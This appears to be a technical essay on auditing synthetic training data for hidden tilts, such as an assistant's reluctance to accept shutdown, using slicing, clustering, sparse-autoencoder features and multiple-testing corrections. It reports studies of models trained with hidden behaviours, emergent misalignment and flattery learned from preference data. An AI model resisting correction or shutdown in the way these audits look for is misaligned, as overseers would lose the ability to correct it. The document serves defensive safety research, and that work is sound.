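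An auditor with a thousand selected rows has enough to score 88 of them. A difference in precision between the audited and reference data is a worse problem. Suppose clean replies average 6 for deference in shutdown conversations and 8 in ordinary ones, and that 60% of the selected rows in the audited data and 80% in the reference data really are shutdown conversations. Without any tilt, the averages would be 6.8 and 6.4, and the assistant in the audited data would look too deferential. If it were actually 1 point less deferential than it should be in the audited shutdown conversations, the audited average would fall to 6.2, only 0.2 points below the reference. The test would then need 784 rows to detect the tilt. The auditor should therefore hand-check a sample of the selected rows from both datasets to estimate each precision.

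### Rubric, reference data and threshold

The rubric defines how the grading model scores a reply. For the shutdown slice, 10 could mean that the assistant stops when asked and 0 that it resists or evades the request. An assistant that says it disagrees and then stops has complied, so disagreement alone should not lower the score. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object through legitimate channels, and the chapter *Being Broadly Safe* says that accepting oversight does not mean blind obedience.

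The rubric also has to take off a point or two for small things, such as the office assistant's habit of asking whether the operator is sure before it acts. If only clear violations lost points, nearly every reply would score 10 and the average would not show the tilt.

The auditor must also state which direction is bad. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, scores conversations from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions. Higher scores are worse on most dimensions but better on a few, such as "admirable". A test for reluctance alone would need 25 rows instead of 32 at the usual error rates, but it would miss an assistant that gives in too easily. That can also be a fault, since under the constitution the duty to accept correction ends if, for example, someone has stolen the model.

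For reference data, the auditor could use shutdown conversations that people wrote or carefully reviewed. The auditor could also give the same opening messages to a trusted model and score its replies, which removes differences in subject and style. But a trusted model from the same family as the generator may share the generator's tilt, and the comparison would not reveal it. The number of clean conversations needed also depends on the classifier's precision. If precision is 60% on both sides, each side needs about 175 rows instead of 63.

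The decision threshold should include a minimum shift as well as a significance level. With 1,000 clean rows from the slice and a known reference average, a test has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.09 SD, which may be too small to matter. The auditor could flag the slice only if the difference is statistically significant and at least 0.2 SD. The plan should also include the response to a flag, such as a test training run or a rewrite of the slice.

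### Committing before seeing the scores

Finally, the auditor records these choices in a dated document, along with the sample size, the exact prompts and the versions of the classifier and grading model. Nobody changes the document after scoring starts.

The auditor can still revise the definition on a pilot sample first. When Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer with a researcher who wanted texts about gender, many of the selected texts only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they were more interested in imbalances of power and changed the description. Such a change improves an audit if it is made before scoring, but after scoring it could turn a failed test into a pass.

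Choosing the test before seeing the results keeps the false-alarm rate known. An auditor who can choose between two definitions, two rubrics and two reference sets afterwards has eight possible tests of one slice. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 34%. They overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the auditor doesn't know by how much. Committing to one test restores the 5% rate for that slice. A list of many slices needs a further correction, which raises the sample sizes required.

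A fixed list also makes versions of a dataset comparable. If an algorithm regroups the rows each time, a change in a group's score may come from the grouping. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), on customer feedback, compares a fixed set of themes with fresh grouping on every run. Comparing two runs first required matching their themes, using a language model's measure of similarity in meaning. With a fixed list, the shutdown slice in March can be compared directly with the shutdown slice in June, as long as the classifier and the rubric stay the same. *Customize judge*, a tutorial for Petri, likewise advises users to keep the scoring dimensions fixed when they compare runs.

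Scores are comparable only when they come from the same list of contexts. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, a largely arbitrary number. A model's average could therefore change between versions of Petri just because the scenarios changed.

A written plan also lets an outsider repeat the audit. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* already asks for model evaluations to be reproducible, and says providers can demonstrate the quality of these evaluations by using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. Dataset audits could adopt the same standard.

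### How a fixed list fails

An audit that uses a fixed list of contexts cannot detect a tilt in a context that is not on the list. Tests of finished models show how much the choice of scenarios matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour by chatting with the model. In some runs, the investigator could also read transcripts from the 106 default scenarios that Petri had at the time.

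With the transcripts, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues attributed Petri's limited value to its default scenarios, which mostly offered opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic has since added more scenarios, but the list is still finite. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post from OpenAI, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures inevitably appear only once people use a model, despite extensive testing.

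A context can also be on the list but have almost no rows. With ten shutdown conversations, the test has a power of about 35% for a shift of 0.5 SD, so it would miss a shift that size about two times in three. The auditor should report such a slice as untested, because readers could take a pass as evidence that it is clean. If the generator is still available, the auditor can use it to produce a few hundred more shutdown conversations and test those. Their scores would show how the generator tends to write them, though the ten original rows might still differ.

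Indirect wording is harder to detect. A manager in the office dataset might write, "We're moving to the new tool on Friday, so please pass your open tasks to Dana." The assistant is about to be replaced, but the message mentions neither AI nor shutdown. A filter that uses little compute could easily miss it. Kim and colleagues found that filters based on the similarity of whole texts recognise topics but lose detail that a condition may depend on. Such a filter could recognise that this message is about office software but miss that the assistant is being replaced.

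Suppose 600 of the 1,000 shutdown requests are explicit and 400 indirect, and the assistant is reluctant only in the indirect ones. A classifier that finds just the explicit requests will produce a slice with perfect precision and no tilt, and scoring more rows from that slice won't reveal the problem. Checking the rejected rows at random is slow, since a sample of 500 would contain about two of the missed requests. An auditor could work more efficiently by writing several indirect requests before the audit, checking that the classifier detects them, and reading the rows it rejected with the least confidence.

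### Do severe harms deserve most of the effort?

The argument for concentrating on severe harms is based on expected harm. Suppose a tilt against shutdown is ten times less likely than a rude tone about invoices but would do a hundred times as much harm. Its expected harm is then ten times as large, so an auditor with limited time should look for it first. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also treats irreversible harms as a special concern. A company can retrain a rude model after complaints, but it may be unable to retrain a model that resists correction.

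The main objection is that the severity of a behaviour in use is a poor guide to which training rows cause it. Training on insecure code led GPT-4o to praise Nazis, and Anthropic found that business training had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tells its AI auditors to expect side effects that arise from a subtle pattern across many examples, even when no row names the behaviour. An auditor who checked only conversations about shutdown, lies and coups could miss all of these causes.

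The objection applies strongly to using severity to choose contexts, but much less to using it to choose dispositions. Resistance to correction is worth finding wherever in the data it comes from, so an auditor can also score invoices, recipes and supplier negotiations for deference and honesty. That scoring would still have missed the insecure code, because its answers were neither openly defiant nor obviously dishonest. Severity is a better guide for testing the finished model, because those tests measure the harmful behaviour directly, whichever rows caused it.

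The shutdown slice also needs only a limited share of the auditor's effort. Once the auditor has checked the definition and scored a few hundred rows, scoring more adds little, and the remaining effort can go to contexts that look harmless.

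## Searching for contexts nobody named in advance

A dataset of 100,000 office conversations contains far more harmless-looking contexts than an auditor could list, so covering them requires an open search. Most of the algorithms for this search come from a related problem, finding the groups of inputs on which a trained model fails even though it does well on average. An auditor who checks a dataset before training has no model failures to count, but can use a disposition score instead.

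### Combining recorded attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which builds slices from recorded attributes. One example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss, an error measure on which 0 is perfect, was 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with a doctorate.

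The search starts with slices defined by a single attribute, such as all men. It compares the average loss in each slice with the average in all remaining rows and expresses the difference in standard deviations. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the search tests it for significance, with a control for false alarms. It then adds a second attribute to the slices that did not qualify, then a third and so on. It does not divide slices that have qualified, so it reports the broadest description that fits. A variant that needs less computation uses a decision tree, which splits the data into separate parts and can therefore find at most one of two overlapping slices.

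Chung and colleagues note that any score can replace the loss. Suppose the invented office dataset records the language and task of each conversation, and the assistant is 0.5 SD too reluctant in the 500 German conversations about invoices. The dataset has 5,000 German conversations and 10,000 about invoices. The shift is therefore 0.05 SD among all German conversations and 0.025 SD among all conversations about invoices, both well below the 0.4 SD threshold that Chung and colleagues used in their experiments. The search then combines language and task, and finds the full 0.5 SD shift in German conversations about invoices.

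A raw disposition score would cause false alarms, however, because Slice Finder compares a slice with the rest of the same dataset, not with clean conversations of the same kind. The auditor can avoid this by scoring a trusted model's reply to the same message and subtracting that score from the original reply's score. Searching these differences targets tilt rather than ordinary variation between contexts. This requires generating and grading one more reply per row.

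Slice Finder is also limited to attributes that someone recorded. A developer who kept the generator's prompts may know the topic, persona and format specified in each one. But probably nobody recorded that a message about a new tool implies that the assistant is about to be replaced.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Medical researchers ran into this limit because X-ray archives record few of the things that make one case harder than another. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled groups of cases that affect how well a model works. They tried three ways to find such groups.

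The most thorough method was to write a fuller list of labels in advance and apply it to every test image. A radiologist labelled hip fractures by location and type, and the labels showed that a model that detected 98.1% of all fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Like any fixed list, this one is limited to what its author thinks of, and new treatments can make it obsolete.

A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained to find collapsed lungs and noticed a group that was missing from the labels. Many of the cases the model missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a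 drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

Finally, the researchers used an algorithm to cluster the images by the model's internal representations, and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Chest drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so clustering would have pointed to the same group with much less work. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%), although the model was much better at recognising implants than other abnormalities. The researchers considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so they could not have found a very rare group this way.

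The problem persists in medical imaging, where *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures that do not match the attributes available to developers.

### Clusters in an embedding space

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, made clustering more systematic. Their method, also called Domino, first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes in such a way that similar inputs get similar lists. It then looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. How well an image fits a group depends on the product

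P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label and prediction | group)^γ.

With γ = 0, the groups depend on similarity alone. A larger γ gives more weight to the mistakes. Domino uses a network that places images and phrases in the same space, so it can also name a group. It chooses the name from thousands of phrases by finding the one closest to what sets the group apart.

An auditor could search for tilt by replacing the last factor with P(disposition score | group)^γ. The embedding should cover only the user's message. If it included the reply, groups could form around reluctant replies, which would do little to identify the context that produced them.

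Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings in which they knew the faulty slice. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, when a classifier had learned a false connection, as with the chest drains, sorting the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security, because the model may be failing on slices that the tool didn't find.

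On natural images, embeddings from the trained classifier did nearly 15 percentage points worse than embeddings from networks trained on broader data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers the explanation that training makes a network ignore details that don't matter for its task, so those details may be missing from the space in which the algorithm looks for clusters. By the same reasoning, a text embedding trained to match documents by subject may lose the tone of a request.

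A later method is easier to adapt because it needs only one number per row. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each row to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then selects a set of rows with a high total loss and many links between them. On the same benchmark as Domino, 47% to 61% of the top ten rows belonged to the true slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino.

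The user has to choose the slice size in advance. If the auditor of the office dataset set it to 5%, the algorithm would return 5,000 rows. Even if these included all 1,000 shutdown conversations, the other 4,000 would dilute the tilt from 0.5 to 0.1 SD. The algorithm also picks rows partly for their extreme scores, so its selection would look tilted even in clean data.

### What people make of a slice

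A slice is of little use until someone can say what its rows have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot, another clustering method, on photographs of five kinds of object. As a baseline, they drew random samples of the model's mistakes. Each method supplied 20 slices.

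Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 photographs, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, and marked the photographs that fitted the description. Three students saw each slice, and together the students wrote 180 descriptions. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured how often the model recognised the object in them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the descriptions.

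| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Students found both Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than random mistakes, and the two sets of slices seemed equally coherent. However, half of what students concluded from PlaneSpot's slices was wrong. In the share of correct descriptions, only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

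More coherent slices did not lead to correct descriptions more often. When at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs matched the description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select the failures within a group and omit similar photographs that the model got right. Someone who sees ten misread photographs of broccoli on pizza will naturally conclude that the model can't handle broccoli on pizza, even if it reads other such photographs correctly.

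People also read the same slice differently. For 75% of the algorithms' slices, at least one of the three students described a different group from the others, and for 30% all three described different groups.

An auditor should therefore treat any description of what the replies an algorithm finds have in common as a guess. Suppose it returns 50 reluctant replies and a reader says they are all about handing over work. The auditor should then select other conversations about handing over work and score those for reluctance. The first 50 can't confirm the guess, because the algorithm chose them for their scores.

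### Turning text into readable features

Text embeddings tend to group documents by subject. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by topics such as money and time. An embedding model that accepts instructions did much the same, even when instructed to group them by style of reasoning.

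Grouping by subject is only partly a drawback when searching for tilt. Shutdown requests share a subject, so clustering the users' messages could well bring many of them together. The auditor would then score the replies in each cluster. But if the assistant were reluctant only when users wrote politely, the affected conversations would be spread across every subject.

Jiang and colleagues' alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the internal state of a language model into a long list of features that people can read. A language model, here called the reader, processes a text in small pieces called tokens and represents each token internally as a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, a, and then rebuilds an approximation of x from it:

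a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function and training sets the weights W and b. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active entries in a, so that only a few are active for any token. In the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, which the company Goodfire had trained on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, a has 65,536 entries and about 121 are active at a time.

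Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs or informal speech. A language model names that thing by comparing ten passages that activate the entry with ten that don't. A document has a feature if at least one of its tokens activates the corresponding entry. The model that reads the documents can be any model that has an autoencoder, regardless of which model generated the data.

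Comparing two datasets is then a matter of counting. For each feature, the auditor subtracts its frequency in the reference data from its frequency in the audited data, and reads the features with the largest differences first. Suppose that in the office dataset the reply asks for confirmation in 40% of the shutdown conversations, compared with 25% in clean ones, and in 8% of all other conversations in both datasets. The audited data also happen to contain more tables:

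| Feature of the reply | Audited data | Reference data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a table, all conversations | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Asks for confirmation, all conversations | 8.32% | 8.17% | 0.15 points |
| Asks for confirmation, shutdown conversations only | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

Over the whole dataset, the difference that matters is 0.15 points, barely more than the 0.12 points that chance typically produces with 100,000 conversations on each side. It would rank far down the list, below the tables. Dilution affects a count of features just as it affects an average score. Comparing features reveals unexpected dispositions, but the auditor must still divide the data into contexts before counting.

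Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on differences they already knew, using film descriptions of different genres and answers in different tones. GPT-5 rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some labels were only loosely related to the true difference. For an "organised" tone, the top feature concerned transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

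They then compared the method with two procedures in which a language model reads pairs of answers, proposes differences, and summarises or clusters them. The feature-based method found larger verified differences on average and used between about an eighth and a half as many tokens. The reduction was greatest in a comparison of many models, where it used 3.5 million tokens and the other procedures used 25 to 28 million, because each text's features have to be computed only once.

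### Features that occur together

Sparse autoencoders can also look for contexts and dispositions at the same time, by searching for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would suggest. Jiang and colleagues measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(i and j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i and j),

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. They discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

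In one test, Jiang and Sun hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. The hidden texts combined things that rarely go together, such as Croatian with emojis, or slang with the rules of baseball. The search recovered the combinations. A language model that read all the texts at once found them unreliably, and its answer could change with the order of the texts. The researchers report that the search still worked with ten such texts among 10,000.

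They also found a real case of a habit tied to a context. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answer. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in many answers to maths problems because the generator had been told to include it. Tulu learned to use the phrase, most often when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes used it when answering coding questions of that kind. The version of Llama used for comparison never did. A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed this one.

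A tilt would usually be harder to find than a stock phrase. In the office example, shutdown requests make up 1% of prompts, and such a request paired with a reply that asks for confirmation makes up 0.4% of the audited data and 0.25% of the reference data. The pair's NPMI is 0.28 in the audited data and 0.19 in the reference data. Jiang and colleagues looked at pairs above 0.6 in their searches of internet text, so their threshold would have excluded this one. An auditor would do better to compare how often each pair appears in the two datasets. However, 65,536 features form about 2 billion pairs, and according to the Alignment Forum post, many candidates result from poor labels or from a single word that activates both features.

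The search can't find anything the autoencoder has no feature for. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 entries, and they suspect the rest are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features before releasing the autoencoder. An auditor who uses this tool to look for deception or abuse may therefore lack the features that would show it.

Dispositions may also be harder to group than styles. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the features related to reasoning, the maths solutions formed groups by style. Nick and Lily tried the same with features for sentiment and emotion, but the resulting groups of social media posts did not match the labels people had assigned. Groups based on ordinary embeddings did not match them either.

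### Letting a language model do the comparison

In February 2026, a more careful comparison weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model procedure and tested it against sparse autoencoder features. They wanted to describe how two models differ, so they compared the models' answers rather than their training data. Both models answered the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm clustered these notes, and a language model summarised each cluster in a sentence, such as "Model A uses more tables".

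Kempf and colleagues then checked the sentences on 500 new prompts. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared in either answer and, when it did, how often it appeared more strongly in the model that the sentence named. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's sentences were more general. For example, it reported that a preview version of Gemini presented information in tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. None of the study's five measures covered cost, so the saving Jiang and colleagues found may still be a reason to use features on a large dataset.

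The general sentences are an advantage in an audit. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice. With the language-model method, they found that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The nearest descriptions from the autoencoder method were about overconfident, simplified solutions and about connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful acts. A hurried auditor could easily miss those. The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases, but it always came from the fine-tuned model.

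Both methods failed on another model, which the researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The methods found that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, which was true but unrelated to the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and the researchers found no answer in the dataset that stated it. A context that makes up 1% of ordinary prompts would appear only about ten times in 1,000, so this kind of search needs many more prompts, or prompts chosen to cover more contexts.

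Kempf and colleagues could score only the differences that the methods proposed. Their results show that most proposals from either method hold up on new prompts, but not how many true differences both methods missed. The procedure also needs two answers to the same prompt, which two separate datasets don't provide. An auditor could generate the second answers with the trusted model that already supplies the reference scores.

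### Reading preference data before training

Preference data already come in pairs. Each prompt has two replies, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. Developers use these data to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to predict what a model would learn from such data, then tested the prediction by training the model.

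They worked with Dolci, an open preference dataset, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For every example, they computed the features of the prompt and the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected reply. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. For each group of prompt features and each group of reply features, they then calculated

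Δ = average difference on prompts of this kind − average difference on all other prompts.

Suppose the preferred reply scores 0.30 higher for flattery than the rejected one when the prompt is about physics, and 0.05 higher otherwise. Then Δ is 0.25, and the auditor can hypothesise that training on these data will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics. The subtraction removes patterns found throughout the dataset, such as longer preferred replies. It would also remove a tilt that is equally strong in every context, but an average over the dataset would reveal that.

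Another version of the procedure starts from the replies and groups examples by the concepts that occur in either reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. It then checks which side of each group the preferences favour. If preferences had helped to form the groups, finding a preference in them would prove nothing. Bhalla and colleagues also split the data in half and kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves.

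After training, they compared the predicted changes in the model's replies with the actual ones. The version that starts from replies explained 90% of the variation between groups of features (R² = 0.9), and the version that starts from prompts explained 58%. The second figure is lower partly because many groups of prompts each made up only about 0.1% of the data, often too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figures measure how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar prompts, not whether it would predict an effect in a distant context, such as praise for Nazis after training on insecure code.

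The hypotheses led the researchers to several faults that an average would have hidden. Dolci contained examples in which the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell in all four models that the researchers tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Starting from prompts, the method also predicted four other behaviours that increased after training: flattery in physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of test questions from well-known benchmarks, and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects.

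The physics case shows why the context matters. Bhalla and colleagues also ran general tests of flattery. The model already scored high on these before training on the preference data, and its score hardly changed afterwards. They found little other data in Dolci that clearly taught flattery, so an auditor who relied on the general tests would have had no reason to look at physics.

Finding a fault was not always enough to remove it. The researchers filtered out examples of the questionable fan fiction, but training still strengthened the behaviour. They then adapted the search to data without preferences and found a much larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data from an earlier stage. An auditor who searches only the latest dataset may therefore find just a small part of the cause.

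### Groups too small or too scattered to notice

Every clustering method requires choosing how finely to divide the data. Suppose an algorithm sorts the office dataset by subject into 40 clusters of 2,500 conversations. If all 1,000 shutdown conversations land in one cluster, that cluster's shift is 0.2 SD instead of 0.5 SD, which an auditor would still detect easily. But suppose the assistant is reluctant only in 400 indirect requests that announce a new tool and ask for open tasks to go to a colleague. These requests could be about any kind of work, and if they are spread evenly, each cluster contains ten of them and has a shift of 0.002 SD, which no test on 2,500 rows would detect.

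Dividing the data more finely helps only if the embedding represents what the affected conversations share. A thousand clusters of 100 conversations could separate the direct shutdown requests almost perfectly, and each of those clusters would be large enough to show a shift of 0.5 SD. The indirect requests might still be scattered among conversations about calendars, invoices and software. An auditor testing all thousand clusters at the usual 5% level would also flag about 50 of them even if the dataset had no tilt.

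## The statistical cost of open search

An open search can test far more than a thousand clusters, because slices may overlap. If a developer records 17 yes-or-no features of each conversation in the office dataset, such as whether it is in German or mentions a deadline, an auditor can form up to 131,072 slices by choosing which features a conversation must have. If the auditor tests 100,000 slices at the 5% level and none has a tilt, the tests will falsely flag about 5,000 of them. If ten slices have a tilt and the tests detect eight, only about one flag in 600 will be genuine.

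### Corrections for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With an overall level of 5% and 100,000 tests, the correction tests each slice at a level of 1 in 2 million. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests. This holds even when slices overlap and their results depend on one another.

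Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that it is often unnecessary to avoid every false alarm. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags (counted as zero if there are no flags). An auditor with 40 genuine flags, for example, can tolerate one or two false ones.

Their procedure uses p-values. A slice's p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice has no tilt. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with i/m × 5%. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. Here is an invented example with five slices:

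| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requests | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Both |
| Supplier negotiations | 0.022 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| Refund requests | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| Travel plans | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Neither |
| Invoices | 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Neither |

The p-value for supplier negotiations is above its own limit, but the procedure still flags that slice because the p-value for refund requests, further down the list, is within its limit. The procedure can flag all three slices because three of the five p-values are 0.028 or lower, whereas five clean slices would produce 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 such values on average. The estimated share of false flags is therefore 0.14 / 3 = 4.7%, which is within the 5% allowed.

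The choice of correction can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's researchers had reported lower mortality with one treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095. Only three results met the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding. When Benjamini and Hochberg applied their own procedure, the limit for mortality was 0.0133, so that result also counted as significant.

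The false discovery rate suits an audit in which each flag leads to a closer look. Benjamini and Hochberg give screening as one of its uses, because too many false leads would burden the confirmation phase. However, their proof assumes that the tests on clean slices are independent, which is not true when slices overlap. When the whole dataset is clean, every flag is false, so limiting the false discovery rate to 5% means limiting the chance of any flag to 5%, the same limit that Bonferroni sets.

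Both corrections require the auditor to know the number of tests, but an interactive search may continue until the user stops it. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing in Slice Finder. The search starts with a budget of false-alarm probability, say 0.05, and allocates part of it to each test. A test that finds nothing reduces the budget by roughly the amount allocated to it, and a flag adds to the budget. With 0.01 allocated to each test, about five tests in a row that found nothing would end the search, while an early flag that added 0.05 would allow about five more tests.

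The order of the tests therefore matters. Slice Finder starts with slices that have the fewest attributes, takes larger slices before smaller ones, and stakes the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems turn up early. This order suits a search for large problems but is a poor fit for a tilt confined to 1% of the data, which may appear only after several attributes have narrowed the slice.

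Chung and colleagues describe the guarantee as a 5% limit on the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of all flags. Taken literally, this limit is impossible to meet for a clean dataset, as Benjamini and Hochberg had pointed out, because every flag is false and the ratio is always 1. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the denominator.

### What more tests cost in rows

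The formula for a single test gives the sample size needed under a stricter threshold. The auditor replaces 1.96 with the threshold for the corrected significance level and keeps the 0.84 that gives 80% power. The table uses the Bonferroni correction and assumes that the reference average is known.

| Number of tests | Threshold | Rows per slice to detect 0.2 SD | Tilt detectable with 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
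| 1 | 1.96 | 196 | 0.28 SD |
| 10 | 2.81 | 333 | 0.36 SD |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 600 | 0.49 SD |
| 100,000 | 5.03 | 861 | 0.59 SD |

Going from ten tests to 100,000 requires only 2.6 times as many rows. A million tests would need 990 rows, 15% more than 100,000 tests need. The number of rows grows this slowly because the tails of the normal distribution are thin. The probability that an average lands beyond z standard errors by chance alone shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z² only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tests, and the number of rows grows with z².

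The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduces the number of rows needed only a little when tilt is rare. If ten of 100,000 slices have a clear tilt, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is ten times the Bonferroni limit, which reduces the 861 rows to about 731. If a thousand slices do, about 467 rows are enough.

An auditor who cannot get more rows loses power as the number of tests grows. With 196 rows per slice, the power to detect a tilt of 0.2 SD is 80% for one test, 50% for ten and about 1% for 100,000. This loss matters because rare contexts have few rows. Still, 100 rows are just enough to detect a shift of 0.5 SD, even among a thousand clusters.

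When clusters do not overlap, dividing the data more finely reduces sensitivity more than the correction does. The smallest detectable tilt is 0.036 SD with ten clusters of 10,000 conversations each, and 0.49 SD with a thousand clusters of 100. The smaller clusters raise it tenfold, and the correction's stricter threshold raises it by only another third.

MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* points out that corrections for multiple tests reduce the power of each test, but that power can also be defined as the chance of detecting at least one effect. Suppose a generator puts a tilt of 0.2 SD into ten separate slices of 500 rows each. With a correction for 100,000 tests, the power for each slice is only 29%, but the chance of flagging at least one of the ten is about 97%. One flag may be enough to make a company delay training on the data until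 it has looked further.

Scoring adds more work to an open search than correcting for multiple comparisons does. An auditor with a list of ten contexts needs to grade about 3,300 replies in total to detect a shift of 0.2 SD in each context. An open search that looks for slices with unusual scores has to grade all 100,000 replies, about 30 times as many. After that, testing each additional slice takes almost no extra work, because the same scores can be reused.

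### Slices chosen for being extreme

A strict threshold also makes the tilts that pass it look larger than they are. With 100,000 tests, a 100-row slice is flagged only if its observed shift is at least 0.50 SD. If its true shift is 0.3 SD, the test will miss it 98% of the time, and in the remaining 2% the observed shift will average about 0.54 SD.

*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* found the same exaggeration in real brain recordings. Samples of 30 gave an average power of only about 10%, and 98.6% of the features that were significant in these samples had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The paper measured effects as a share of variance, which for small effects grows with the square of the shift, so a fivefold exaggeration corresponds to a shift a little more than twice its true size.

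An exaggerated estimate can leave the follow-up test with too few rows. An auditor who believes the 0.54 SD estimate would plan to confirm it with 27 new rows. The true shift of 0.3 SD requires 88, so a test with 27 would fail to confirm a real tilt about two times in three. Requiring a minimum shift of 0.2 SD does not help, because every 100-row slice that passes the corrected threshold already exceeds that minimum.

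The false-alarm rate also rises if the auditor uses the same rows to choose slices and to test them. Slice Finder, for example, uses the same data to filter slices by its 0.4 SD threshold and to test the ones that pass. Suppose an auditor searches 10,000 clean slices of 25 rows each. By chance, about 230 will exceed 0.4 SD. All 230 will have p-values below 0.023, because the filter selected them for being extreme.

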